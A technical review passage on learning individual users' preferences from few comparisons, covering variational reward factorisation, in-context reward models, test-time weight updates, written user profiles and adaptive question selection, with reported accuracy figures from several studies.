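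Swap-guided preference learning adds a training loss based on this test. The loss is lowest when the means for a user and their imaginary opposite point in opposite directions and the variances match. Two further transformations then make the normal distribution more flexible. They shift it using only the part of the encoder's output that reverses when the answers are reversed, and stretch it using only the part that doesn't. Finally, the reward network uses the code to rescale its representation of each response.

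On UF-P-4, the flexible distribution alone raised accuracy with the larger Llama model from 57.2% to 59.1%, and adding the swap loss raised it to 62.1%. The rescaling made little difference on clean data but helped with noisy labels. When Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels, the smaller model scored 61.4% with rescaling and 58.1% without it.

### Weighing answers by their reliability

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* combines an encoder with low-rank structure. Its method, variational reward factorisation (VRF), turns each comparison i into its own normal distribution, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and merges them as follows:

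μ_u = (Σ μ_i/σ_i²) / (Σ 1/σ_i²), σ_u² = 1 / (Σ 1/σ_i²).

More informative comparisons get more weight, and the variance falls with every answer. If each of the n comparisons has variance s², the combined result has variance s²/n, as in the one-dimensional example.

VRF then compares this distribution with a set of typical preference patterns, each also a normal distribution, and gives closer patterns more weight for that user. The weights add up to 1, and each pattern has its own reward function. Training also keeps users near the typical patterns, which is how VRF pools information across users. When the reward functions with the most weight for a user disagree about a pair, VRF moves its predicted probability towards 50%.

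This caution made the predictions more trustworthy on PRISM, where VRF's probabilities were off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. VRF showed no such improvement on Reddit TL;DR with 150 comparisons per seen user.

Zhao, Dang and Grover developed group preference optimisation to predict how groups answer multiple-choice questions. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next choice directly from representations of earlier ones, without a separate code. In the tests in *One Adapts to Any*, this method and the shared model both scored 64.2% on unseen PRISM users, and the method beat the shared model by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points on Reddit TL;DR.

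*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) applies neural processes to reward models and to the language models that generate responses. A neural process is a network trained on many related functions so that it can predict the rest of a new function from a few of its values. Here, each user's reward is one such function. The basic version encodes each example separately, averages the encodings and predicts from the average.

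A plain average doesn't reflect how much evidence there is, since ten identical answers produce the same average as one. VRF's merging rule keeps this information. Replacing the rule with a plain average lowered accuracy for unseen users from 61.6% to 60.6% on PRISM and from 62.4% to 61.8% on Reddit TL;DR, but barely changed it on PersonalLLM.

### Accuracy for new users

The table shows how well these methods predicted the choices of new users. In each row, the results for the shared model and VPL come from the same study as those for the newer method.

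| Dataset | Data from each new user | Shared model | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-4 | 2 to 4 comparisons | 56.9% | 56.9% | 58.1% (swap-guided) |
| UF-P-4 | Up to 8 comparisons | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% (swap-guided) |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 comparisons | 90.5% | 86.9% | 95.1% (VRF) |
| PRISM | About 10 comparisons | 60.2% | 58.8% | 61.6% (VRF) |
| PRISM | About 3 conversations | 64.2% | 64.0% | 64.9% (Meta Reward Modeling) |
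| Reddit TL;DR | 50 comparisons | 60.4% | 56.7% | 62.4% (VRF) |
| Reddit TL;DR | 50 comparisons | 68.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% (Meta Reward Modeling) |

The gains reach four or five percentage points with simulated users, but only one or two with real people. The way PersonalLLM was built also favours low-rank methods such as VRF. VPL scored below the shared model in every row from the VRF study. If collapse had been VPL's only problem, it would have scored about the same as the shared model, so it must have had some other problem there.

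Models adapted better when they had more answers from the new user. On UF-P-4, the swap-guided method's lead over the shared model grew from 1.2 points with two to four comparisons to 4.5 with up to eight. In *One Adapts to Any*, accuracy also rose steadily with the number of examples for every method tested, though LoRe, which fits each user's weights from scratch, gained noticeably only once it had more examples.

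VRF's lead over the next-best method on PRISM was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user gave a single comparison. One choice reveals very little about a person, so most of that lead probably comes from what VRF learned about people in general, though the comparison also shows what subject the person asked about.

### Training on synthetic users

The earlier users can be synthetic. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), generated over a million comparisons from synthetic users and used them to train a language model with 3 billion parameters. Each training example contains several of one user's comparisons, followed by a new prompt with two responses. Relative to the original model, training makes the response this user prefers more probable and the other less probable. The change in a response's probability serves as its reward, so there is no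 separate reward model.

In an optional step, the model writes a description of the user based on their comparisons, then uses it when answering. During training, the researchers rewarded the model for descriptions close to the true one.

Their largest test used 1,500 personas that varied in age, location and gender. Many of the initial descriptions were too vague to settle a choice. A persona with no stated diet, for example, might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When this happened, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a detail to the description to keep later choices consistent with it. This reduced the randomness of the labels from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. The researchers also discarded choices that changed when they swapped the order of the responses, and regenerated data when users disagreed too much, since a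 model can transfer little between people who have nothing in common.

The win rate is the share of cases in which a judge preferred a model's answer to the original model's. With a language model judging on behalf of the personas, FSPO won 82.6% of the time on new users and new questions, or 90.3% with the written description. VPL won 67.3% of the time, and the original model won 90.9% when given the true description. In a separate test on reviews of films and books, using eight comparisons instead of four raised FSPO's win rate only from 78.4% to 80.4% for the kinds of user it had trained on.

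Ordinary preference training, which uses no information about the user, achieves much of this improvement. It won 72.4% of the time in the test with 1,500 personas, so personalisation accounts for about 10 of the 33 points by which FSPO exceeded 50%.

In the human test, Singh and colleagues had 50 people make some choices and then compare personalised answers with unpersonalised ones on 11 questions. People preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained to imitate answers from the synthetic dataset 72% of the time. The results show that training on synthetic users can produce answers real people like, but because the test did not include a model with ordinary preference training, they don't show how much of the benefit came from each person's own choices.

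### Who supplies the comparisons

Few-shot methods need little data from a new user because other users have already supplied a lot.

| Method and dataset | Users in training | Comparisons in training | Comparisons from a new user |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL, UF-P-2 | 2 simulated | About 8,000 | 8 |
| Swap-guided learning, UF-P-4 | 4 simulated preference patterns | About 111,000 | Up to 8 |
| VRF, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 45,000 | 9 |
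| VRF, PRISM | 623 real | About 5,700 | About 10 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit TL;DR | 20 real | 2,000 or 3,000 | 50 |
| FSPO, three tasks | Up to 1,500 synthetic per task | Over 1 million | 4 or 8 in the reviews test |

In the UltraFeedback tests, the methods learned each preference pattern from thousands of training comparisons from earlier users, so a new user's answers only had to show which pattern applied. How much data this saves depends on how many new users share a pattern that is already in the training data.

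In the one-dimensional example, knowing the population replaces 20 answers from each new user. If learning about the population takes 45,000 comparisons, as many as VRF used on PersonalLLM, it reduces the total number of comparisons only when there are more than 2,250 new users. With 100 new users, asking each of them for 20 more answers would take 2,000 comparisons. A developer might still prefer to collect the 45,000, because paid annotators can supply them, while a new customer may not be willing to answer even 20 extra questions.

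Knowledge of the population saves the most answers when people vary little, which is also when personalisation matters least. If s²/t² is 200, knowing the population is as informative as 200 answers from each user, and a new user's own ten answers then reduce the squared error by only 5%. If people vary so much that s²/t² is 2, knowing the population is as informative as two answers, and the user's ten answers reduce the squared error by 83%.

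The counts also omit comparisons used to build the starting model. Meta Reward Modeling starts from a frozen reward model already trained on pooled preferences, whereas VRF starts from a general language model. The shared models built on these starting models scored 64.2% and 60.2% respectively on unseen PRISM users. The studies used different subsets of PRISM, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the four-point gap is larger than the gain from personalisation in either study.

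Synthetic users require computation instead of people's time, but they may differ from real people in ways the developer cannot see. In the one-dimensional example, if their average taste is one standard deviation from the real average, the pooled error after ten answers rises from 0.67 to 1.1. At two standard deviations, it rises to 2.4, which is worse than the error of 2 from using the new user's answers alone. Generating more synthetic users in the same way would not reduce this error, because they would have the same wrong average.

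## Can a language model infer a person's preferences from comparisons placed in its prompt?

A language model can infer some of a person's preferences from comparisons in its prompt, but small models often make little use of which response the person chose. Larger models do better, though a handful of examples has usually raised their accuracy by only a few percentage points. The method, called in-context adaptation, needs no training for each user. The developer puts the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, marks which response the user chose in each, and asks the model to judge a new pair.

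### What the model brings to the task

In-context adaptation relies on what the model learned before it saw any data about the user. A language model trained on text from millions of people may already have learned that someone who rejects a chatty answer to a programming question probably dislikes emoji too. This knowledge acts as a prior, like the population average in partial pooling, and makes up for answers the user hasn't given. But no formula sets how much weight the user's own answers get, so the developer has to measure it by testing.

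Some developers ask an ordinary language model which response the user would prefer. Others train a reward model on data from many earlier users, putting some of each user's comparisons in the prompt, which is a form of meta-learning.

Prompt length limits both approaches. A comparison includes a question and two responses, so it might be 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The 60 comparisons per user in the running example would then fill 60,000 tokens, which add to the computation needed to score every new response. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* that such long inputs may also make the reward harder to learn.

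### Swapping the labels

Wang and colleagues tested whether trained in-context reward models take account of the user's choices. They gave each model four comparisons from a simulated user, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some or all of them without changing the text. They kept only swaps for which every simulated user who fitted the new labels preferred the opposite response in the pair the model was judging. A model that used the labels correctly would therefore have reversed its prediction every time. Averaged over three datasets and two models, only 14% of initially correct predictions changed.

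This resistance was an error here, because the simulated users followed fixed rules and the swapped labels were consistent with only one conclusion. It can be sensible with real people, whose answers are noisy.

On UF-P-2, adding example comparisons to the prompt raised one model's accuracy on its own training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, and the other's from 49.6% to 99.8%. On new pairs, they predicted only 53.3% and 51.9% of choices correctly. During training, the models most likely memorised which sets of examples went with which answers. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked, but both simulated users' example questions came from the same pool of 100, so only the labels could distinguish the users.

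Telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. On UF-P-2, the share of reversed predictions rose from 7% to 9%. On UF-P-4, it fell from 21% to 8%, but accuracy also fell, from 60.5% to 58.8%.

The models in these tests were small, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may use labels better. But when Nam and colleagues trained in-context reward models on their own version of UF-P-2, accuracy rose only from 59.6% with 0.5 billion parameters to 61.8% with 7 billion. Their smallest shared model scored 58.1%.

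### Storing comparisons in the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), uses the comparisons to adjust some of the model's weights just before it scores a new response. It changes a matrix W in every sixth layer, which multiplies a list of activations k to produce part of that layer's output. For each comparison, the model processes the chosen and rejected responses separately. P-TTT takes the activations at the last token of each, k⁺ and k⁻, which summarise the whole response, and applies the update

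W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here η is a step size and v is a direction derived from the model's final reward layer, which training links to high reward. When the model later scores a response with activations k, the updates change this layer's output by

η v Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻) · k,

where the sum runs over the user's comparisons. A response that resembles those the user chose therefore moves towards a high reward, and one that resembles those they rejected moves towards a low one. The labels determine the sign of each term, so they directly affect the score.

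Wang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model with one such layer, swapping all the labels exactly reverses this correction. The prediction changes only if the correction outweighs the model's initial leaning. Suppose the model initially favours response A by 0.3 and the user's comparisons add 0.5, totalling 0.8. Swapping the labels makes the total −0.2, so the prediction changes. If the comparisons add only 0.2, swapping the labels lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.1 and the prediction stays the same. In the full experiments, 78% of initially correct predictions reversed.

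Like Meta Reward Modeling, P-TTT takes a gradient step from a shared starting point, but it uses a simpler loss. The update for a comparison doesn't depend on how well the model already predicted it, and computing it takes a single pass without backpropagation, the usual but more compute-intensive way to find gradients. The developer trains the whole model on many users so that these simple updates lead to good predictions.

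The table shows accuracy on new pairs for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

On UF-P-2, the two methods that used the labels to change weights scored 69.6% and 75.4%. The methods that fed the comparisons into a network as input, including variational preference learning and its swap-guided successor, all scored below 54%. The form of the weight update also mattered, since accuracy on UF-P-2 fell to 50.1% when Wang and colleagues used an update designed to predict the next piece of text. Keeping the comparisons in the prompt as well as in the weights made almost no difference, and leaving them out of the prompt made scoring 1.7 to 1.8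 times as fast.

These results come from simulated users who gave four comparisons each. Only the PersonalLLM test included users whose preferences were absent from training, and it had 20 of them alongside 100 users seen in training. The correction is a sum over comparisons, so it tends to grow as a user supplies more. A model trained with four comparisons per user might need a smaller step size to work well with 60.

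### A limit on judging strength

A model that uses the labels can still misjudge how strong a user's preferences are. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, proved this for a highly simplified transformer. Each comparison in its prompt consists of φ̃, the difference between the features of two responses, and a label z, which is +1 or −1 depending on which one the user chose. The user has weights θ and follows the Bradley-Terry model. The transformer has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that combines information from different parts of a prompt. After M comparisons, it predicts the choice for a new pair φ̃_q with probability

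σ( (1/M) Σ_j z_j φ̃_jᵀ U φ̃_q ),

where U is a matrix learned from earlier users and fixed afterwards.

All that this layer retains about a user is the average of zφ̃, which is the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. With unlimited comparisons, it approaches

μ(θ) = E[ tanh(½ φ̃ᵀθ) φ̃ ].

The probabilities would be correct for every user only if Uᵀμ(θ) = θ for every θ. No fixed matrix U can satisfy this, because tanh flattens as preferences grow stronger, so μ(θ) levels off while θ keeps growing.

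The proof uses a single feature that differs by +1 or −1 and a population in which tanh(θ/2) is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best U in that example is about 2.6, which gives the following predictions with unlimited data.

| User's weight θ | True chance of choosing the preferred response | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

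The predicted probabilities are wrong, but the model still ranks the preferred response first every time, so its pairwise accuracy doesn't suffer. With several features, the flattening can also distort their relative weights and cause wrong rankings, depending on how the features are distributed. If the differences follow a normal distribution, some fixed U ranks every pair correctly for every user, although training may not find it.

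The paper's introduction calls adaptation to unseen users from binary choices "fundamentally impossible", even for expressive transformers with unlimited data, but the proof does not support such a broad claim. Zhu and colleagues' bound implies that maximum likelihood recovers θ from binary choices as comparisons accumulate, provided they vary in every relevant direction. The choices therefore contain enough information, but one layer of linear attention cannot extract it. Deeper transformers may be able to, and Sun and colleagues cite work that constructs transformers capable of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Their limitations section more accurately describes the analysis as one of linear attention.

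Like this layer's prediction, P-TTT's correction adds up differences between chosen and rejected responses and applies a fixed multiplier. A one-layer version would therefore have the same difficulty with strength, even though it uses the labels correctly.

### Adding response times

People tend to answer faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues describe this with the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence builds up at a rate d, with random noise, until it reaches one of two thresholds. If d is the difference in score between the responses, the average label is tanh(d/2) and the average response time is tanh(d/2)/(2d). Dividing one by the other removes the tanh:

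d = ½ · (average label) / (average response time).

When d rises from 4 to 6, the chance of choosing the preferred response goes from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference that would take hundreds of answers to detect, but the average time taken to choose falls by 31%. Sun and colleagues proved that if the layer receives the ratio of label to time instead of the label alone, its predictions converge on the true score differences for any user, including one unlike those in training.

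However, the formula applies to averages, so the method needs K people with identical tastes to answer each question. The bound on the squared error contains a term of order 1/K that asking more questions does not reduce. A personalised system usually has only one such person. It could ask them the same question repeatedly, but they would probably answer faster once they remembered it. With long responses, people may also spend much of the measured time reading. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times can be hard to collect reliably.

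In simulations with GPT-2, using response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for users unlike those in training. For users like those in training, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

The researchers also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of options, where each option gave them one of two foods at random. They trained GPT-2 on most of the participants and tested it on the rest, treating the test group as one new type of person.

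| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy with choices only | Accuracy with choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Going from 4 to 16 examples helped twice as much when the model was also given response times. But each option's features came from the participant's own food ratings, so the model had direct information about individual tastes even without any example choices. Developers seldom have comparable information about a language model's responses.

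### Turning comparisons into a profile

A developer can shorten the prompt by replacing the comparisons with a written description of the user's preferences. The user can read and correct this description, unlike a list of learned numbers. But it is difficult to write one from comparisons because they don't show why the user preferred an answer. Someone who picked a short, friendly answer may have liked its length, tone or content.

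*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that infers a user's preferences by testing guesses. The method asks a language model to predict each of the user's choices and explain its reasoning, then keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions. It repeats this ten times on random subsets and selects the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user. The language model then writes a persona based on this set. A similar search, with the persona in the prompt, picks the most useful comparisons to include as examples.

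With so little data per user, this selection can pick a guess that fits only by chance. If ten guesses that predict at random are each tested on the same three comparisons, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots, and on about 720 PRISM participants. The median user had supplied 7 comparisons on Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

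| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Shared reward model, fine-tuned | 71.5% | 63.5% |

In this model, the persona adds nothing to the gain from the examples. Personas helped more in the 8-billion-parameter version, where they raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 57.4%, although the margin of error was about four points. The personas also matched individuals only loosely. Ryan and colleagues had another language model compare the 70-billion-parameter model's personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted. It found a strong match for 56% of personas paired with the right participant and 46% to 47% of those paired with a random one.

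The shared model in the last row learned from tens of thousands of pooled comparisons and did better than every prompt. Adding personas to its input raised accuracy by less than a point, well within the margin of error. Prompting scored low partly because the researchers kept only pairs on which five language-model judges tended to disagree.

PLUS (preference learning using summarization), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the model that writes the profile. A summariser with 3 billion parameters reads the user's history and produces a short description z. A reward model then uses z to score two responses, y⁺ and y⁻, of which the user chose y⁺. The summariser's own reward is

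log σ( r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z) ),

which is higher when the description makes the user's actual choice look more probable. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns what the reward model needs, and the reward model learns to use the summaries.

On UF-P-2, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 69.4% with these summaries, compared with 59.9% when the summariser was untrained. A reward model told the simulated user's true preference scored 69.1%, so the summaries conveyed all the useful information about which of the two types a user was. On UF-P-4, the shared model scored 53.5% and a model told the true preference scored 70.6%, and the summaries closed only about half of that gap. With summaries by GPT-4o, a much larger model, even a larger reward model scored only 59.3% on UF-P-2, so a general ability to summarise was evidently not enough.

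Wang and colleagues reran PLUS on their version of UF-P-2 with four comparisons per user, and it scored only 51.8%. Their shared model also scored lower than Nam and colleagues' shared model, so the two versions of the dataset differ. Even so, PLUS's advantage over the shared model shrank from 11 percentage points to 2.

Nam and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to infer preferences in general or only to recognise familiar ones. They trained the models on simulated users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. A model with the comparisons in its prompt fell from 100% to 72.5%, while PLUS fell from 99.8% to 93.7%.

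The gains were much smaller with real people. On new conversations from PRISM participants in the training data, PLUS correctly predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 60.1% for the model given comparisons in its prompt and 59.8% for the shared model. Distributional preference learning, which models how much people disagree without distinguishing between individuals, reached 61.8%. The personalised reward models, including PLUS, performed poorly for people outside the training data.

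Summaries can also work without rejected responses. When Nam and colleagues gave the summariser only the responses the user had chosen, accuracy on UF-P-2 fell by about one point, to 68.3%. That suggests ordinary conversations could replace some comparisons, but the simulated user had picked each response as the better of two. In ordinary conversations, people usually see only one response, and they may not like it.

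### Larger models and more examples

Ryan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that accuracy rises with the number of examples. When they used Llama 3.3 to predict the preferences of Chatbot Arena users, each additional comparison between 2 and 15 raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, and five were enough to beat the same model with no information about the user. However, the result for each number of comparisons includes only people who had supplied at least that many, so part of the trend may reflect differences between frequent and occasional users.

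*AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether newer language models can stand in for human annotators, found that the benefit of adding examples levels off sooner. It varied the number of random examples in the prompt from 0 to 15 on five datasets. In most cases, results changed little after three to five examples, though two of Google's Gemini models kept improving up to 15 on one dataset. These examples show how annotators in general judge, which a capable model may have largely learned already. One person's unusual tastes could take more examples to convey.

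A profile also helps stronger models less. In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 68.1% of choices on Chatbot Arena with no information about the user, more than Llama 3.3 did with personas and examples. Adding personas and examples lowered Gemini's accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 66.4% but raised it on PRISM from 56.5% to 57.8%. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data.

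Nam and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they gave two OpenAI models PLUS summaries of 308 new PRISM users. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.1%, but the newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without the summaries. Some of GPT-4o's gain may have come from general advice in the summaries about what people like. The three new users' summaries printed in the paper all mention clear or detailed explanations, and Nam and colleagues did not test the models with another user's summary.

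*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by pairing two good responses, only one of which met a particular user's criteria. Without information about the user, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 72% and 76% across three subject areas, GPT-5.1 between 65% and 71%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 67% and 74%. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to overlap between individual criteria and what most people want. A judge given the user's criteria was almost always right, so the difficulty lies in inferring them.

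Adding up to ten of the user's past questions, with their accompanying explanations, made the reward models less accurate than with no history. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn that history into a list of likely criteria. This restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. The histories contained no comparisons, so the result shows that models can struggle with raw background information, but it doesn't show how well they would use labelled choices.

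*APeB* (2026) provides better evidence that language models can use a history to tell one person from another. Three models had to predict which of two products a shopper had bought, in 500 shopping sessions. The shopper's own history raised accuracy substantially, while an equally long history from a different shopper barely helped. Eldagla and colleagues similarly checked low-rank reward models and found no difference between one user's weights and another's. Purchases may be easier to predict than preferences between responses, because a shopping history can directly show the brands, sizes and prices someone prefers.

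## Which questions and answers reveal more than a random comparison?

A comparison reveals the most about a user when people with different tastes would answer it differently and the system can't yet predict that user's answer. In simulations, choosing such comparisons has reduced the number of questions needed by between a sixth and nearly two thirds. A written statement can reveal more, because "I don't want jargon" applies to every future pair in which one response contains more jargon. But choosing questions well helps only if the system's model can represent the user's tastes, and written statements are useful only when people can describe what they like.

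### The cost of predictable questions

Thirteen noiseless answers are enough to identify one of 8,192 preference patterns only if each question divides the remaining patterns in half. A question on which all the remaining patterns agree eliminates none of them. Most random comparisons fall somewhere in between, and many split the patterns unevenly because one response is better.

Suppose that for each pair, a random 90% of patterns favour one response and the remaining 10% favour the other. A wrong pattern then agrees with the user's true pattern with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so about 8,191 × 0.82ⁿ wrong patterns remain after n answers. It takes 61 answers to bring this number below 0.05. If the random pairs divided the patterns evenly, 18 would be enough.

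### Choosing the next question

Consider a system that allows for four preference patterns and has learned from earlier users how common each one is: short and formal (45%), short and casual (20%), long and formal (5%), and long and casual (30%). Each user's answer matches their pattern 90% of the time. One selection rule picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the pattern:

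gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | pattern)].

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would be if the system knew the user's pattern.

| Choice offered | Chance of the first answer | H(answer) | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal or casual, same length | 50% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Short or long, same tone | 62% | 0.96 | 0.49 |
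| Correct or incorrect, where every pattern favours the correct one | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Two responses that every pattern values equally | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the answer is completely unpredictable because the user has no preference, so it reveals nothing. A system that looked only for unpredictable answers might waste a question on this pair.

The system asks about tone, and the user picks the formal response. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each formal pattern by 0.9 and of each casual one by 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The four probabilities become 81%, 4%, 9% and 6%. The chance that the user likes short answers rises from 65% to 85%, even though the two responses were the same length, because most earlier users who liked formal answers also liked short ones. A question about length would now gain 0.29 bits and a second one about tone 0.21, so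 the system asks about length next.

The other common rule suits low-rank models. It asks about the direction in which the user weights are least certain. Let d be the difference in features between two responses. Shenfeld and colleagues keep a running matrix

M = βI + Σ σ′ d dᵀ,

where the sum covers the comparisons the user has already answered, σ′ is the slope of the logistic function at the predicted score difference, and β is a small constant. They then look for the pair with the largest √(dᵀM⁻¹d).

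Suppose there are two features, length and tone, and the user has judged 20 pairs that differed only in length, by 1. If each choice was close to even, σ′ is 0.25, and with β = 1 the entries of M are 6 for length and 1 for tone. Another pair that differs by 1 in length scores √(1/6), or 0.41, while one that differs by 1 in tone scores 1. The system therefore shows the user the pair that differs in tone. Shenfeld and colleagues have a language model generate two responses that differ in the desired direction, so a suitable pair doesn't have to exist already. Unlike information gain, their score ignores how noisy the new answer will be.

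Before language models became common, roboticists used similar rules to decide which two robot movements a person should compare. A system that has to serve the user while it learns can please them by showing responses it already expects them to like, but *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) warns that always asking about the current favourite can leave a system stuck on a second-rate option.

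### How many questions selection saves

With simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues needed 15 selected comparisons to reach the accuracy that took more than 40 random ones. Their headline figure of about ten answers per user also comes from simulation. Their study with 28 volunteers had no group that answered randomly chosen questions, so it does not measure how many questions selection saves with real people.

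*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller saving in an experiment with CAPE, a system that asks users directly about the qualities they want in a response. For example, it might ask how much humour they want on a scale from 1 to 5. For each task it can ask about 15 qualities, of which a typical simulated user cares about two to four. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together. It then asks a new user five questions, predicts the rest of their profile and passes the profile to a language model, which writes the response.

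The table gives the results as a share of the improvement that a language model achieves when it knows the user's full profile.

| Subject | Average profile, no questions | CAPE, five questions | Language model trained to ask, five questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2% | 77.4% | 71.4% |
| Mathematics | 74.3% | 80.1% | 76.2% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1% | 87.3% | 71.3% |
| Common sense | 72.4% | 78.2% | 55.2% |

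Using the average profile without asking any questions achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement, and CAPE's five questions added four to six percentage points. Most of this added gain came from the learned correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed them, the results stayed close to the average profile's, however many questions the system asked. Selecting the questions mattered less, since five selected questions did about as well as six random ones.

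The size of the pool may explain why selection helped Shenfeld and colleagues more. Five random questions cover a third of CAPE's 15 qualities, and the correlations help to predict the others. Random pairs of responses, by contrast, can differ in many ways at once or hardly at all, so there is more to gain from selecting them.

The language model in the last column had 8 billion parameters, compared with about 12,000 in CAPE's statistical model. Bose and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions, but it received a reward only at the end of each conversation, which made it hard to learn which question had helped. After training, it asked every user the same questions in mathematics, whatever they answered. Larger models without such training can also ask badly. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to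 ask about preferences led to a response that matched the user less well than a generic one.

Some newer systems divide the work between a statistical model and a language model. For example, one prompt in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives a language model candidate preference profiles with their probabilities and instructs it to write the single question that would reveal most about the user.

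### Selected questions in a real survey

*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) tested question selection on real people's answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and immigration. An encoder was trained on 3,956 American and British respondents. For 848 others, the system chose which of about 131 recorded answers to reveal, one at a time, then predicted answers it had not seen. It scored each question by how much the answer would reveal about the ones it had to predict, so it avoided questions about irrelevant attitudes. It stopped when the best remaining question scored less than a set fraction of the first question's score.

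One answer produced 43.5% of the accuracy gain from knowing all of a respondent's answers, and two produced 70.1%. The system stopped after eight questions on average, having achieved 93.5% of the gain. On PrimeX, a smaller survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, it achieved 62.5% of the gain and stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions.

These shares make the differences in accuracy look larger than they are. On the World Values Survey, a standard adaptive test reached at most 42.2% of the gain, but its accuracy was only 1.65 percentage points lower than VISTA's. This implies even the full set of answers improved predictions by only about three points. The comparison also reflects differences in how the systems predicted answers, not just in how they selected questions.

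Shorter questionnaires may also produce better answers, since people take less care as a long survey goes on. The experiment could not measure this benefit because its respondents had already completed the whole survey.

### Fixed questionnaires

Adaptive selection requires a system that can update its estimates and find or generate a new pair of responses after every answer. Giving everyone the same questionnaire is simpler. The developer can then write the pairs and compute their features in advance, and each user's answers can stay on their own device.

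In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires of this kind with fewer than 100 questions. They showed the whole questionnaire to GPT-4o and asked it to name 20 features on which the responses differed, such as humour. A small language model then scored every response on each feature from 1 to 5. This left only 20 weights per user to learn, and learning one user's weights took about a second on an ordinary processor.

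Each question offered three or four responses instead of two. A choice from four equally likely options carries up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison, but the user has to read twice as many responses. The ELIP dataset contains everyday questions with answers that vary in expertise, detail and tone, and the DnD dataset contains situations from a fantasy role-playing game. The table shows how often each method, using the small language model Phi-4-Mini, predicted the user's choice on new questions.

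| Dataset | Answers used for fitting | Random guess | Answers in the prompt, better of two versions | Separate reward model | FaST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIP | 50 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 72.0% | 75.3% |
| DnD | 64 | 33.3% | 45.5% | 63.9% | 69.4% |

The separate reward model fitted 99.6% of its training choices on ELIP, so it had largely memorised them. FaST had too few weights to do that, and on ELIP it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 answers. But GPT-4o simulated all the users, and the eight ELIP users were the eight combinations of three binary preferences. Thonet and colleagues also did not compare their questions with others, so the results support using a few well-defined features more than they support any particular choice of questions.

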